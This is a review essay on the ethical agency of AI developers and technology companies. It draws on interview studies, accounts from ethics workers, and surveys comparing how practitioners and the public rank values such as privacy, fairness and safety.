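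Interviews with 40 developers for *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023) suggest that developers have some authority to intervene in a system for ethical reasons, but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. This is a serious problem for the surveys, because an engineer who regards the threshold of a trafficking detector as a purely technical setting would count as someone whose work raises no ethical issues.

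### How people who build AI agents reason

More recently, Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, studied 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. They gave the participants three invented business cases that became more troubling in stages. In one, an agent assigned jobs to field workers. Participants then learned that customers were using its recommendations to decide on bonuses and promotions, and later that the agent favoured men, younger workers and people without children.

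Roberts and Zarrin expected the participants to weigh values such as fairness, privacy and safety, but most of them rarely did. The researchers sorted their reasoning into three types:

- Customer-centred reasoning was about what is legal, what is good for business and what the customer should be free to choose. One software engineer asked whether it would be the fault of OneNote, a note-taking program, if someone used it to plan a robbery.
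- Design-centred reasoning was about safeguards, such as having a person review the agent's suggestion and make the final decision.
- Ethics-centred reasoning appealed to fairness or the good of society even where the law and company policy were silent. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said one product manager.

Most participants relied mainly on one type of reasoning. The product manager, for example, reasoned from ethics in eight of the ten stages. If this is common, members of a team could agree on every principle and still fail to address each other's concerns about the scheduling agent. One might ask what the customer ordered, another might propose a human check, and a third might object to any system that penalises parents.

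The three types are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The cases were hypothetical, and Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that some answers could have fitted more than one type. They quote one engineering manager as an example of design-centred reasoning and later describe the same manager as consistently customer-focused. The finding that participants seldom mentioned ethical values depends less on how answers were sorted into types, and it is consistent with what the Australian practitioners said about legality five years earlier.

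### From a quiet fix to resignation

Developers who recognise a problem usually start by suggesting a small fix. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose manager wanted an app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their personal phones. The engineer suggested switching the tracking off whenever someone left the work site. The manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the solution as too much work.

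Others present an ethical objection as a business one. A researcher who worried about surveillance wanted to move a project from facial identification, which finds out who is in a picture, to facial verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. The researcher told management that the team was too small for the harder task, and management agreed. This was skilful, but it worked because the less worrying option was also the easier one. The ethical objection also went unrecorded, so if the company hired more people, the next team would not have to answer it.

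People who openly appeal to principles can fare worse. An interviewee in the aid sector cited their organisation's code of ethics when arguing that it should investigate or halt a job-matching app, because nobody was properly vetting the employers. The interviewee also recalled that after they raised an ethical concern, a director warned them that the sector was small and their career in it was "pretty much over".

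Some engineers refuse a task without saying so. One, whose task was to get around spam filters, deliberately wrote a poor program, and another only pretended to do the work. This is the hardest response to defend, though it is easy to sympathise with, because the employer never learns of the objection and nobody can tell the engineer if he or she is mistaken. It also lets a single developer secretly block a product that other people may want.

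Refusing openly is easier for developers who are senior and have other projects to move to. One respondent's company let anyone opt out of working on software for military use. Moving to another project lets engineers avoid work they object to but doesn't stop the project, whereas an ultimatum can. An engineer on hospital software believed that a rushed update would endanger patients, so he refused to do the work and told a manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

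Resignation was typically the last resort. Two participants in Ryan and colleagues' workshops had left jobs over such conflicts. One was early in their career and liked their colleagues, but felt the company was rushing out poor products and profiting from its customers' ignorance. The other spent about six months trying to persuade an employer to stop relying on flawed research. Neither managed to change their company, and both thought it could have avoided the conflict by listening.

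Whether a resignation changes anything seems to depend on how easily the employer can replace the person. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been more ethical to accept the work and do it badly. But a contractor who quit heard that the client then cancelled the project. Another interviewee, who had been the only competent software developer on a team, doubted that the team could finish without them. Some engineers avoid the problem by choosing their employers more carefully. One considered moving to another state because so many local jobs were in defence.

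Developers complain most often about pressure to work quickly, which is more ordinary than any of these confrontations. Most of the workshop participants disliked having to put speed before quality, and one thought this was especially hard on junior developers. The nine AI practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) also described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection. In Olson and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 22 people who said their employer cared most about release deadlines thought this interfered with how teams handled ethical issues. That is a small group, and most respondents said their employer's top priority was quality.

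### Who can afford to object?

Software engineers are well paid and usually in demand, and some of those Widder and colleagues interviewed thought this left them freer to speak up than most employees. One argued that engineers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics because they could find another job within weeks. Others felt less free because they had children, medical conditions or no savings. One felt free to act after inheriting life insurance money from a parent. Immigrants on the American H-1B visa are tied to an employer, and if they lose their job they have to find a new one quickly or leave the country. A company that employs many people in these situations may therefore hear fewer objections even if its products are just as troubling.

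Workplace culture had less predictable effects. Respondents said that hostile or very hierarchical managers made it harder to raise a concern, but a few said the same about friendly ones, because it is awkward to accuse a likeable boss of wrongdoing. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely, because the manager's opinion mattered less. Consultants and contractors also depended on pleasing the client to get their next contract.

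Objecting could also be miserable. The engineer who had argued about flood insurance quit several jobs over ethical concerns and recalled vomiting in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after failing to get a concern resolved.

The results of Olson and colleagues' survey are less bleak. Among the 123 people who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, 61% felt that colleagues valued their opinions on these issues. A quarter could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never shared their views with someone more senior. Of those who answered a question about whether sharing their views influenced the product, 27% said it rarely or never did, so most had seen it make a difference at least some of the time.

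This difference probably comes from how the researchers recruited people and what they asked. Widder and colleagues attracted engineers who had a story to tell, and people remember confrontations. Olson and colleagues gave everyone a list of issues that included accessibility, where objecting might only mean asking for better colour contrast. Managers can accept many such requests without giving up anything they care about.

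Women and Black respondents in the Prolific survey were more likely than men and white respondents to share concerns with senior colleagues and to feel that people valued their opinions. Olson and colleagues conclude that practitioners from marginalised groups are both more sensitive to ethical issues and better able to act on them. The sample can't support such a general claim. Its two largest groups were 62 white men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones, and 72 participants were South African, so the effects of gender, race and country are almost impossible to separate. The researchers suggest that South African workplaces may be more open to dissent because of a tradition of shared responsibility known as Ubuntu and corporate governance that gives employees and communities more say. If they are right, a Black woman at a Californian firm may find it no easier to object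 than her white colleagues, and possibly harder.

People who often spoke up were more likely to say that doing so influenced the product. Olson and colleagues suspect that employees whose managers ignore them eventually stop speaking up. Another possible explanation is that people who already have some power are more willing to speak up.

### Why stated values are a poor guide to conduct

Almost all of this evidence comes from volunteers describing themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of ethics probably care more about ethics than their colleagues do. Recruiting through personal networks adds to this bias. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, for example, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) used their own industry contacts to find their seven interviewees and some of the 51 respondents to their survey on how personal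 values influence AI development. Participants may also remember themselves as braver or clearer than they were. Readers hear only the engineer's side of each dispute, so they can't tell whether the client who "didn't care" about flood insurance had a reason.

Other biases can make surveys undercount conflicts. Many developers have signed non-disclosure agreements or fear for their jobs, and may leave out the worst things they have seen. The true number of conflicts is therefore not necessarily lower than the surveys suggest.

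A better test is to compare what people say with what they have done. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) did this in a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. It asked participants which companies they had applied to, how they ranked what they wanted from a job, and how much they would mind if their work served the military, invaded privacy or caused certain other harms. When someone had applied to a company whose record conflicted with their stated concerns, the survey software showed them examples and asked for an explanation.

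Participants ranked pay highest of the six named factors, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.0. Nearly two-thirds of the final-year students and recent graduates had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among participants who had applied to a company linked to something that concerned them, 55% said the examples made them less likely to apply there. About a fifth of those who would apply anyway said that salary and prestige mattered more, and similar numbers wanted to know more about the role or thought such companies were impossible to avoid. Some participants argued that the company would hire someone else if they didn't apply, and one joked about accepting any internship to avoid homelessness.

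Not all of the students were ignoring their values, since nearly half had no concern about their work serving the military, and some said they would be proud if it did. Applying for a job also doesn't commit a student to taking it, and one who ranks ethics last may still refuse to work for the worst employers. Even so, the ranking helps to explain why general statements about ethics predict so little. Of the practitioners surveyed by Morley and colleagues, 91% said that ethics is very important. A person can sincerely say this while caring more about rent, location and interesting work, and only a question that makes them choose between these will reveal it.

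A survey labels an issue as ethical, but at work the same issue may look like a deadline or a client's request. Abdalla and colleagues cite the idea of "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing the moral side of a decision and so break their own principles without feeling that they have. Euphemisms contribute to this, as does a series of small steps that each seem harmless. Nearly all the students came from degree programmes that taught some ethics. The study had no comparison group without such teaching, so it can't show whether the lessons had any effect, but any effect was too small to move ethics very far up the list.

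The students also thought their concerns were unusual. About 30% were concerned about their work serving the military, but they guessed that only 17% of people in their field felt the same way. On privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but they guessed that only 1% of the field was. If they were wrong about their peers, some of them will keep quiet at work about objections their colleagues share. But they may have been right, since students who volunteer for a survey like this could well be more concerned than their peers.

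## When do company goals override ethical concerns?

In the late 2010s, large technology companies began hiring ethics workers to bring ethical concerns into product development. These workers may also deal with concerns that developers raise. Their experience is good evidence of what happens to ethical concerns inside a company, because they raise them as part of their job and often see the outcome.

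*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at firms with at least 6,000 employees. The researchers, one of whom worked at Google, contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the worst cases may be missing.

Most of the ethics workers found product teams agreeable, although some colleagues became defensive or treated ethics as somebody else's problem. But whether a team followed the ethics workers' advice depended largely on personal relationships and office politics. Frimpong's study of ethics suppression also found no company that openly dismissed responsible AI. Company goals seem to override ethical concerns mostly through ordinary routines, such as deadlines and performance reviews, that don't require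 anyone to decide against a principle.

### Launch dates and late reviews

Executives often set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, according to Ali and colleagues. Product managers, who controlled their teams' time, then resisted any recommendation that might delay the launch. One former ethics worker described a typical reply: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Reviews also tended to come late, after a team had trained its model. Suppose the training data for a hiring tool includes few people over 50. If a reviewer notices this at the design stage, the team can collect better data, but a week before launch the reviewer can only ask for a delay. Ethics workers had better experiences when they joined a project early, which suggests that part of the conflict between speed and ethics comes from the timing of reviews. But several also said that some features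 should not use AI at all, and a team that exists to build such a feature is unlikely to welcome that advice at any stage.

Deadlines may also affect what people notice. Malone-Gawu uses the term "bounded ethical rationality" for the way people's moral reasoning narrows under time pressure and performance targets.

### Harm that nobody counts

Many technology companies steer their teams with a "North Star" metric, a number such as monthly users that everyone tries to raise. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a company that made its money from engagement. The intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. That required firm evidence that the platform caused real-world harm. The intern never saw anyone find it, partly because the company's data systems did little to support such research.

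A company can reasonably ask for evidence before it changes a successful product. Without proof of harm, this company kept raising engagement, but apparently nobody had to prove that more engagement was safe.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Their employers most commonly judged them on work that generates revenue. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. An employee who spends a month preventing a harm may therefore look less productive than one who spends it adding a feature.

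More measurement would not necessarily help. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. When the ethics workers studied by Ali and colleagues gave engineers fairness tools, the engineers wanted to know whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. However, some of the trade-offs that teams feared may not exist. One ethics worker often met engineers who expected fairness measures to make their models less accurate, but found that accuracy didn't fall in practice.

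### Reorganisations and disappearing ethics jobs

Technology companies often reorganise their teams so that they can change direction quickly. The intern at the engagement company had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. Reorganisations probably do more damage to ethics work than to sales, because a sales team keeps its budget and targets when its manager changes, while an ethics worker who relies on a sympathetic manager has to start again with a new one.

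Companies can also cut ethics jobs. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Deb Donig reports that roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor fell from 58% of jobs in "responsible tech" in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while technical jobs focused on compliance grew to 66%. Donig adds that many of the remaining ethics positions are temporary and advisory.

Donig concludes that the field "has largely evaporated" but does not explain how the jobs were counted. The share of ethics jobs could also have fallen because other kinds of work grew. But for growth alone to explain the drop from 58% to 8%, the total number of jobs would have had to increase about sevenfold in four years. Some ethics jobs probably disappeared, though the figures do not show how many, or whether the new compliance staff took over part of the work.

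### Responsibility without authority

Ethics workers who can't require a change have to persuade someone with the authority to make it. A former ethics worker at a large company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president was willing to let the ethics team get in the way of a launch. Others described careful diplomacy, such as working out how often they could message an engineer without becoming a nuisance.

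Some managers never meet the ethics staff. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never felt a need to consult the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large firms whether their companies had an AI ethics team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. The sample is tiny, but it is hard to see how an ethics team can influence products if product managers don't know it exists.

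Ethics workers with influence but no authority also take a personal risk when they object. One left a company after realising that, if a problem appeared close to a launch, they would have to expose it without any protection. Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought this pressure was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt obliged to speak up because they had experienced discrimination. These accounts come from a few people, and Olson and colleagues' survey suggests that employees from marginalised groups do not always feel less able to speak up.

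Later research describes the same pattern. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of studies, reports that nearly all of them mention a lack of organisational support and many link staff shortages to burnout. *Who Governs the Builders?*, a University of Manchester study led by Alessia Vlasceanu, draws on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the university's September 2026 announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*, the engineers could name safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to add them. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The team plans a larger survey to test the findings.

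As a remedy, participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine-learning conference proposed vetoes that no one could overrule. People at many levels, from individual employees to oversight committees and outside investors, would be able to block an AI system. This would give ethics workers authority, but it would also let one cautious employee block a product that many citizens want. The participants had also chosen to attend an event about responsible AI, so they may favor such vetoes more than other people do.

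### When the process works and the product stays the same

All these mechanisms contribute to decoupling. A company can separate its policy from its practice, for example by promising fairness reviews and never holding them. It can also separate its practice from its results, by holding every review and still launching the same products. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second form because the results are so hard to measure. This form is also harder for outsiders to detect, since the company can truthfully say that it reviews everything.

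In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found signs of company goals overriding ethical concerns in interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at American technology companies. Many had established standard documents, tools and release procedures, but these often had little effect on the direction of products. The Manchester researchers use the harsher phrase "compliance theatre".

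For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of them "ethics owners" responsible for ethics across their company. They argue that three beliefs shape how the industry handles ethics: that talented engineers are the best judges of a problem, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. A company with these beliefs will tend to respond to a scandal with a checklist for its engineers, as long as the checklist doesn't cost too much. Completing the checklist can then make the ethical work seem finished.

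Metcalf and colleagues compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly but gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. Metcalf and colleagues think technology companies are in a worse position, because NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable.

If they are right, the new structures that Rakova and colleagues recommend could fail in the same way as the old ones. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described organisations that had set up formal processes but still rewarded complicated technical solutions, whether or not anyone needed them. But the benefits of early reviews suggest that better procedures can help even when nobody's beliefs change. A manager who thinks the market is always right may still accept a fairness test months before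 a launch, even if they would reject the same test the day before.

Public evidence probably makes companies look somewhat worse than they are. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so outsiders hear mostly about failures. This secrecy also prevents companies from learning from each other's good decisions.

### The harm is in somebody else's module

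AI systems consist of self-contained modules that one person can use without knowing how another made them. This helps to explain why the AI engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed, at every stage from research to finished product, so often saw ethics as somebody else's job.

A researcher who had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models couldn't think of a worrying use specific to it. Someone whose work was similarly far from users compared it to making the machines that make pipes. If a customer turned a pipe into a gun barrel, they said, the engineer couldn't prevent the harm "because I didn't make the gun".

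Another engineer had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. This engineer knew that translations could be biased, but expected the next engineer to know this too and thought the client was ultimately responsible. A technical lead at a company closer to the users, which made virtual-reality services for defence clients, was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, because this made it possible to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

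None of these positions is absurd, since the researcher could not have foreseen every use of a general method and the translation engineer did not control what the client would do. But if they are all right, nobody has the job of preventing the harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find out where a failure began or who could fix it. This can also happen inside a single company. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how, when several teams share accountability, it becomes so diluted that no one has to answer for the outcome.

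Growth makes ethical concerns harder to address. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees knew all the current clients of a software framework but expected to lose track once there were 10,000. Others used growth as a reason not to discuss ethics at all, since the discussion might drive customers away.

The division of labour can also hide a harm from everyone who doesn't examine the details of a project. A client asked one engineer's team for "object tracking" in a garment factory. Colleagues who saw only that phrase would have had no reason for concern. But the engineer inspected the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them for taking breaks. The team gave the project a low priority until the client lost interest.

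### How advocates win colleagues over

Ethical work still gets done in these companies, often because someone is good at persuasion. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI at work, mostly at large technology companies. Sixteen were colleagues of two of the researchers, who are affiliated with Microsoft. Only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions.

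The researchers identified 14 strategies. One advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, all red, which rated the company's progress as "crawl" on a scale of crawl, walk and run. The executives asked how to get to "walk", and the advocate gave them a timeline and a list of the staff needed. Another told a product team that its decision to keep AI away from confidential emails was a responsible-AI measure, so the team would be continuing something it had already begun. Where a company had a binding policy, advocates could point out that a product had to meet a minimum standard before launch, though many preferred to use this power gently.

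Several ethics workers avoided ethical terms altogether. One talked to product teams about good design from the user's point of view. Another, in Ali and colleagues' study, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product".

The interviews show what advocates do, but not how often their work changes a product. The work can also be exhausting. One advocate presented a fairness goal to an executive as something customers cared about, but the executive kept treating it as an accusation of racism. Others began to approach only colleagues who cared. This is understandable, but the teams that most need advice may then get the least.

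Presenting ethics as quality also limits which concerns an advocate can raise. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers made progress when they could describe a change as preparation for regulation or as quality control. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics". This approach works well for a speech recogniser that fails for people with strong accents, because that failure makes it a worse product. It is much less useful against the garment-factory system, because a more accurate version would have been better at catching people who were resting.

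### Does ethics pay?

The advocates' argument depends on the claim that ethics is good for business. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees claimed less, saying that ethics never makes money but "can save you a lot of money". None of these studies measured profits, and people who have to persuade their managers to support ethics have a motive to believe that it pays. Still, ethics can pay in at least four ways.

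- **Reputation.** One interviewee's company cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using its software unethically. The interviewee thought executives had acted because public opinion affects profits. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that ethical problems with AI might hurt its revenue.
- **Regulation.** A fine turns harm to others into a cost for the company. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Nearly half of Widder and Nafus's interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which suggests that legal duties reach engineers who ignore other principles.
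- **Customers.** Some buyers want evidence that a product is safe, and a former social-media executive told Metcalf and colleagues that companies would respond if people stopped using badly designed services.
- **Recruitment.** Some engineers find it hard to defend their work to friends and family, and a bad record can put applicants off, as it did many of the students whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed. But those students still ranked pay above ethics, so a company that pays well can probably fill its jobs.

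Reputation and customer demand reward ethical conduct only if outsiders can recognise it. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees thought that using terms such as "responsible AI" in a sales pitch "could only help you". If customers can't tell a careful company from one that only uses these terms, a company can win them over more cheaply by using the terms than by acting on them.

The business case for preventing harm is weakest when the harm falls on people outside the deal, because the company bears less of the cost. In a hypothetical example, a company can fix a product by delaying its launch for a month, at a cost of $1 million. Without the fix, the product will do $5 million of harm to people who aren't customers. There is a 10% chance that a journalist or regulator will find out, which would cost the company $6 million. The expected cost to the company of launching without the fix is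 therefore $600,000, so skipping the fix saves it $400,000 on average, even though the fix would prevent five times as much harm as it costs. If the chance of discovery rose to 20%, the expected cost would be $1.2 million, and the fix would be cheaper.

Company goals also override ethical concerns more easily when harms take a long time to appear. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that product teams with short deadlines rarely consider long-term outcomes. If a harm appears five years after launch, the manager who approved the product may already have been promoted for launching it on time and moved to another role.

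Even a company that wants to behave well may worry about rivals that don't. An executive told Metcalf and colleagues that following rules "that kind of don't even exist" would put the company at a disadvantage. This worry is probably most serious for start-ups, which can fail before a good reputation earns them anything. The 2026 review of industry practice found that start-ups have more trouble getting support for responsible AI than large companies do.

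A law that applies to every competitor reduces this disadvantage. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief by Ali's team, reports that ethics workers thought regulation would make executives take their work seriously, especially if it came with financial penalties. But the team also warns that a uniform rule could cause harm, for example by requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users to prove that it treats them fairly.

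## What do citizens want from AI, and can it be built in?

Developers and companies may each be wrong about citizens' values. Developers who object to a product often believe they are protecting the public, and companies often say they are building what people want. Several research teams have checked by asking people who work on AI and the general public similar questions.

### How developers and the public rank values

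In an early comparison, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to pick the five values that mattered most for AI systems from a list of 12 with short definitions. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had answers from 516 Americans who roughly matched the US census, 607 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 140 AI practitioners.

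Of the public sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public did, and they picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When the researchers described particular systems, such as one that diagnoses disease, practitioners also rated most of the values less important than the public did.

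Jakesch and colleagues then made people choose between pairs of values. All three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, but this choice depended heavily on the system's purpose. People tended to favour performance in a medical system and fairness in one that assesses loans.

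That preference wouldn't settle the dispute at the hypothetical bank, because the survey defined a fair system as one that "treats all people equally", and supporters of either lending policy could accept that definition.

Jakesch and colleagues estimate that differences in political leaning account for about 27% of the gap between how practitioners and the public valued fairness. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public sample. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance. An engineer who argues for fairness on behalf of disadvantaged people may therefore care about it more than many of those people do.

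Most of the practitioners answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the industry. The survey also came out before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had knowingly used an AI system.

### Different values or different forecasts?

More recent surveys have found much wider gaps, but mostly in what people think AI will do. Two people who want the same things can disagree about an AI tutor because only one of them expects children to learn from it. Evidence from classrooms could settle that disagreement. But people who agree that children will learn from the tutor can still disagree about whether a machine should teach them, and classroom evidence could not settle that.

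Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts drawn from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the experts were far more optimistic about jobs, the economy and medical care, with 84% of them and 44% of the public expecting a positive effect on medical care. But 62% of the experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with only 33% of the public, which is a disagreement about what will happen rather than about values.

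The two groups were much closer on questions about control and oversight. Just over half of each group wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives, and 55% of each were highly concerned about biased decisions. Where the experts worked seemed to matter more. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

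University College London surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and first reported the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares the survey answers of 4,260 researchers in many countries with earlier polls of the British public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

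The researchers cared less than the British public about whether AI systems can explain their decisions. This is closer to a real difference in values, because respondents had to weigh explanations against accuracy. One might also expect this difference between people who build AI systems and people affected by their decisions.

Other differences may be smaller than they look. Of the academic researchers, 47% said that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, as did 43% of those in industry and 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Excluding those answers, between 45% and 50% of each group held this view.

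*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report produced at the AI developer Anthropic, compared American adults with the company's staff. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, puts the samples at 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff and reports that the groups had similar views of what AI can do today. But on average, employed adults thought AI would be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while the staff thought 75%.

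| Question | Source | AI experts or staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Sacher and colleagues | 91% | 39% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | Pew Research Center | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more about too little government regulation than too much | Pew Research Center | 56% | about 60% |

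The gaps are large in the top two rows of the table, which are mainly forecasts, and almost disappear in the bottom two, which are closer to values.

In both groups that Sacher and colleagues studied, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff and the public therefore seem to reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different forecasts. They could still make different choices, since an employee and a citizen who both expect mass unemployment could disagree about whether faster medical research would be worth it.

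A larger survey by the same company comes closer to testing that. For the first results of the Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov polled 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research, but nearly half of respondents wanted no AI in their own jobs, even for the tasks at which they thought it most capable. People were more willing to accept AI where they rated it more highly, so forecasts about quality matter, but many would apparently turn down a tool they believed would work.

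About 6% of the respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They had fewer fears about AI and trusted the companies more, but 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of all respondents. Even if more experience with AI brought people's forecasts closer to those of developers, it might not much change their wish for outside control. But these enthusiasts chose to use AI heavily, so the comparison can't show how the same use would affect a sceptic.

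### How fast, and at what cost?

People's opinions about the speed of AI development depend on both what they expect to happen and what they value. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was moving too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). One person may say "too fast" because they expect to lose their job. Another may expect to keep theirs but dislike how much of life is coming to happen through software. A company could reassure the first person by offering retraining, but that wouldn't address the second person's objection.

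In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast (76% against 54%), but similar shares of both wanted human control.

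These ratings show which aims people care about, but respondents could call every aim important without giving anything up. Research by King's College London asked the British public about a trade-off, and two-thirds favoured close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, concluded that the British public wants better AI rather than a slowdown. Her conclusion is compatible with the poll, since people may accept a delay to get more oversight without wanting the delay itself.

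### Surveillance and weapons

Surveillance was among the five most common fears in Anthropic's survey. But a national average can hide the views of the people a surveillance system affects most. Communications of the ACM reports that a British survey of 3,513 adults found Black and Asian respondents much more concerned than others about facial recognition and its use in policing. A police force that set the threshold for a face-matching system by average public approval would give these communities' views little weight, even though it might stop their members more often.

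There is less evidence about what citizens want from military AI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI, and found much weaker support for military work than for healthcare and education. Similarly, military use was the most common concern among the software engineers surveyed by Widder and colleagues. Because these surveys covered researchers and engineers, they do not show what the public thinks. A useful poll would have to ask about each military use separately, since even a researcher who wants less military funding may accept software that intercepts missiles and reject software that chooses human targets.

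### Preferences across countries and uses

People can easily call every principle important, so for *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between imaginary AI systems. Each system had four of the 11 principles that Jobin and her co-authors had found in published guidelines. Each participant compared 11 pairs of systems, all for the same use (medical care, a loan application or education).

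The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle. A system's value, V, is the sum of the weights of its principles, and the probability that someone chooses system A over system B is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

With the weight of solidarity set at zero, privacy had the highest weight at 0.226, followed by fairness at 0.176 and transparency at 0.155. If two systems are identical except that one offers privacy and the other offers solidarity, the formula predicts that 56% of people will choose the one with privacy. If the choice is between privacy and fairness, it predicts that 51% will choose privacy. The average ranking is therefore a weak guide for a design team that has to trade one principle for another.

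Some participants also had very strong preferences that don't show in the average. Carroll and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their choices. For 13% of participants, privacy had a weight of 1.57, so about 83% of them would choose it over solidarity. Another 8% cared most about avoiding harm, and 32% gave moderate weight to nearly everything. The remaining 47% had almost no preferences except a slight one for responsibility. About one in eight users might therefore find a product that ignored privacy intolerable, even if it seemed acceptable to most.

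The researchers call the largest group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI. The group's lack of clear preferences is weak evidence for either conclusion, because people who found the options too similar, or who clicked quickly to collect their payment, would produce the same pattern.

Preferences also differed by country and by use. Chinese participants gave privacy about a fifth of the weight that Australians did. Some of this gap could be noise, because estimated weights shrink when people choose less consistently, and the Chinese weights were low for most principles. But the order also differed, with fairness and transparency ranked highest in China and privacy in Australia. People gave extra weight to avoiding harm in medical care and put fairness first in lending. Participants came from paid online panels, so the results are better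 evidence that preferences vary than of what any country wants.

Interviews show more concretely what people want a product to do. For *What is unethical about software?*, Elias, Humbert and colleagues (2025) talked to 19 people living in the Netherlands, 16 of whom brought up privacy without prompting. One had texted a friend about a raincoat and soon afterwards saw one advertised on Instagram. A development team can provide the clearer information and greater control over apps that the interviewees wanted, but not the regulation they also wanted.

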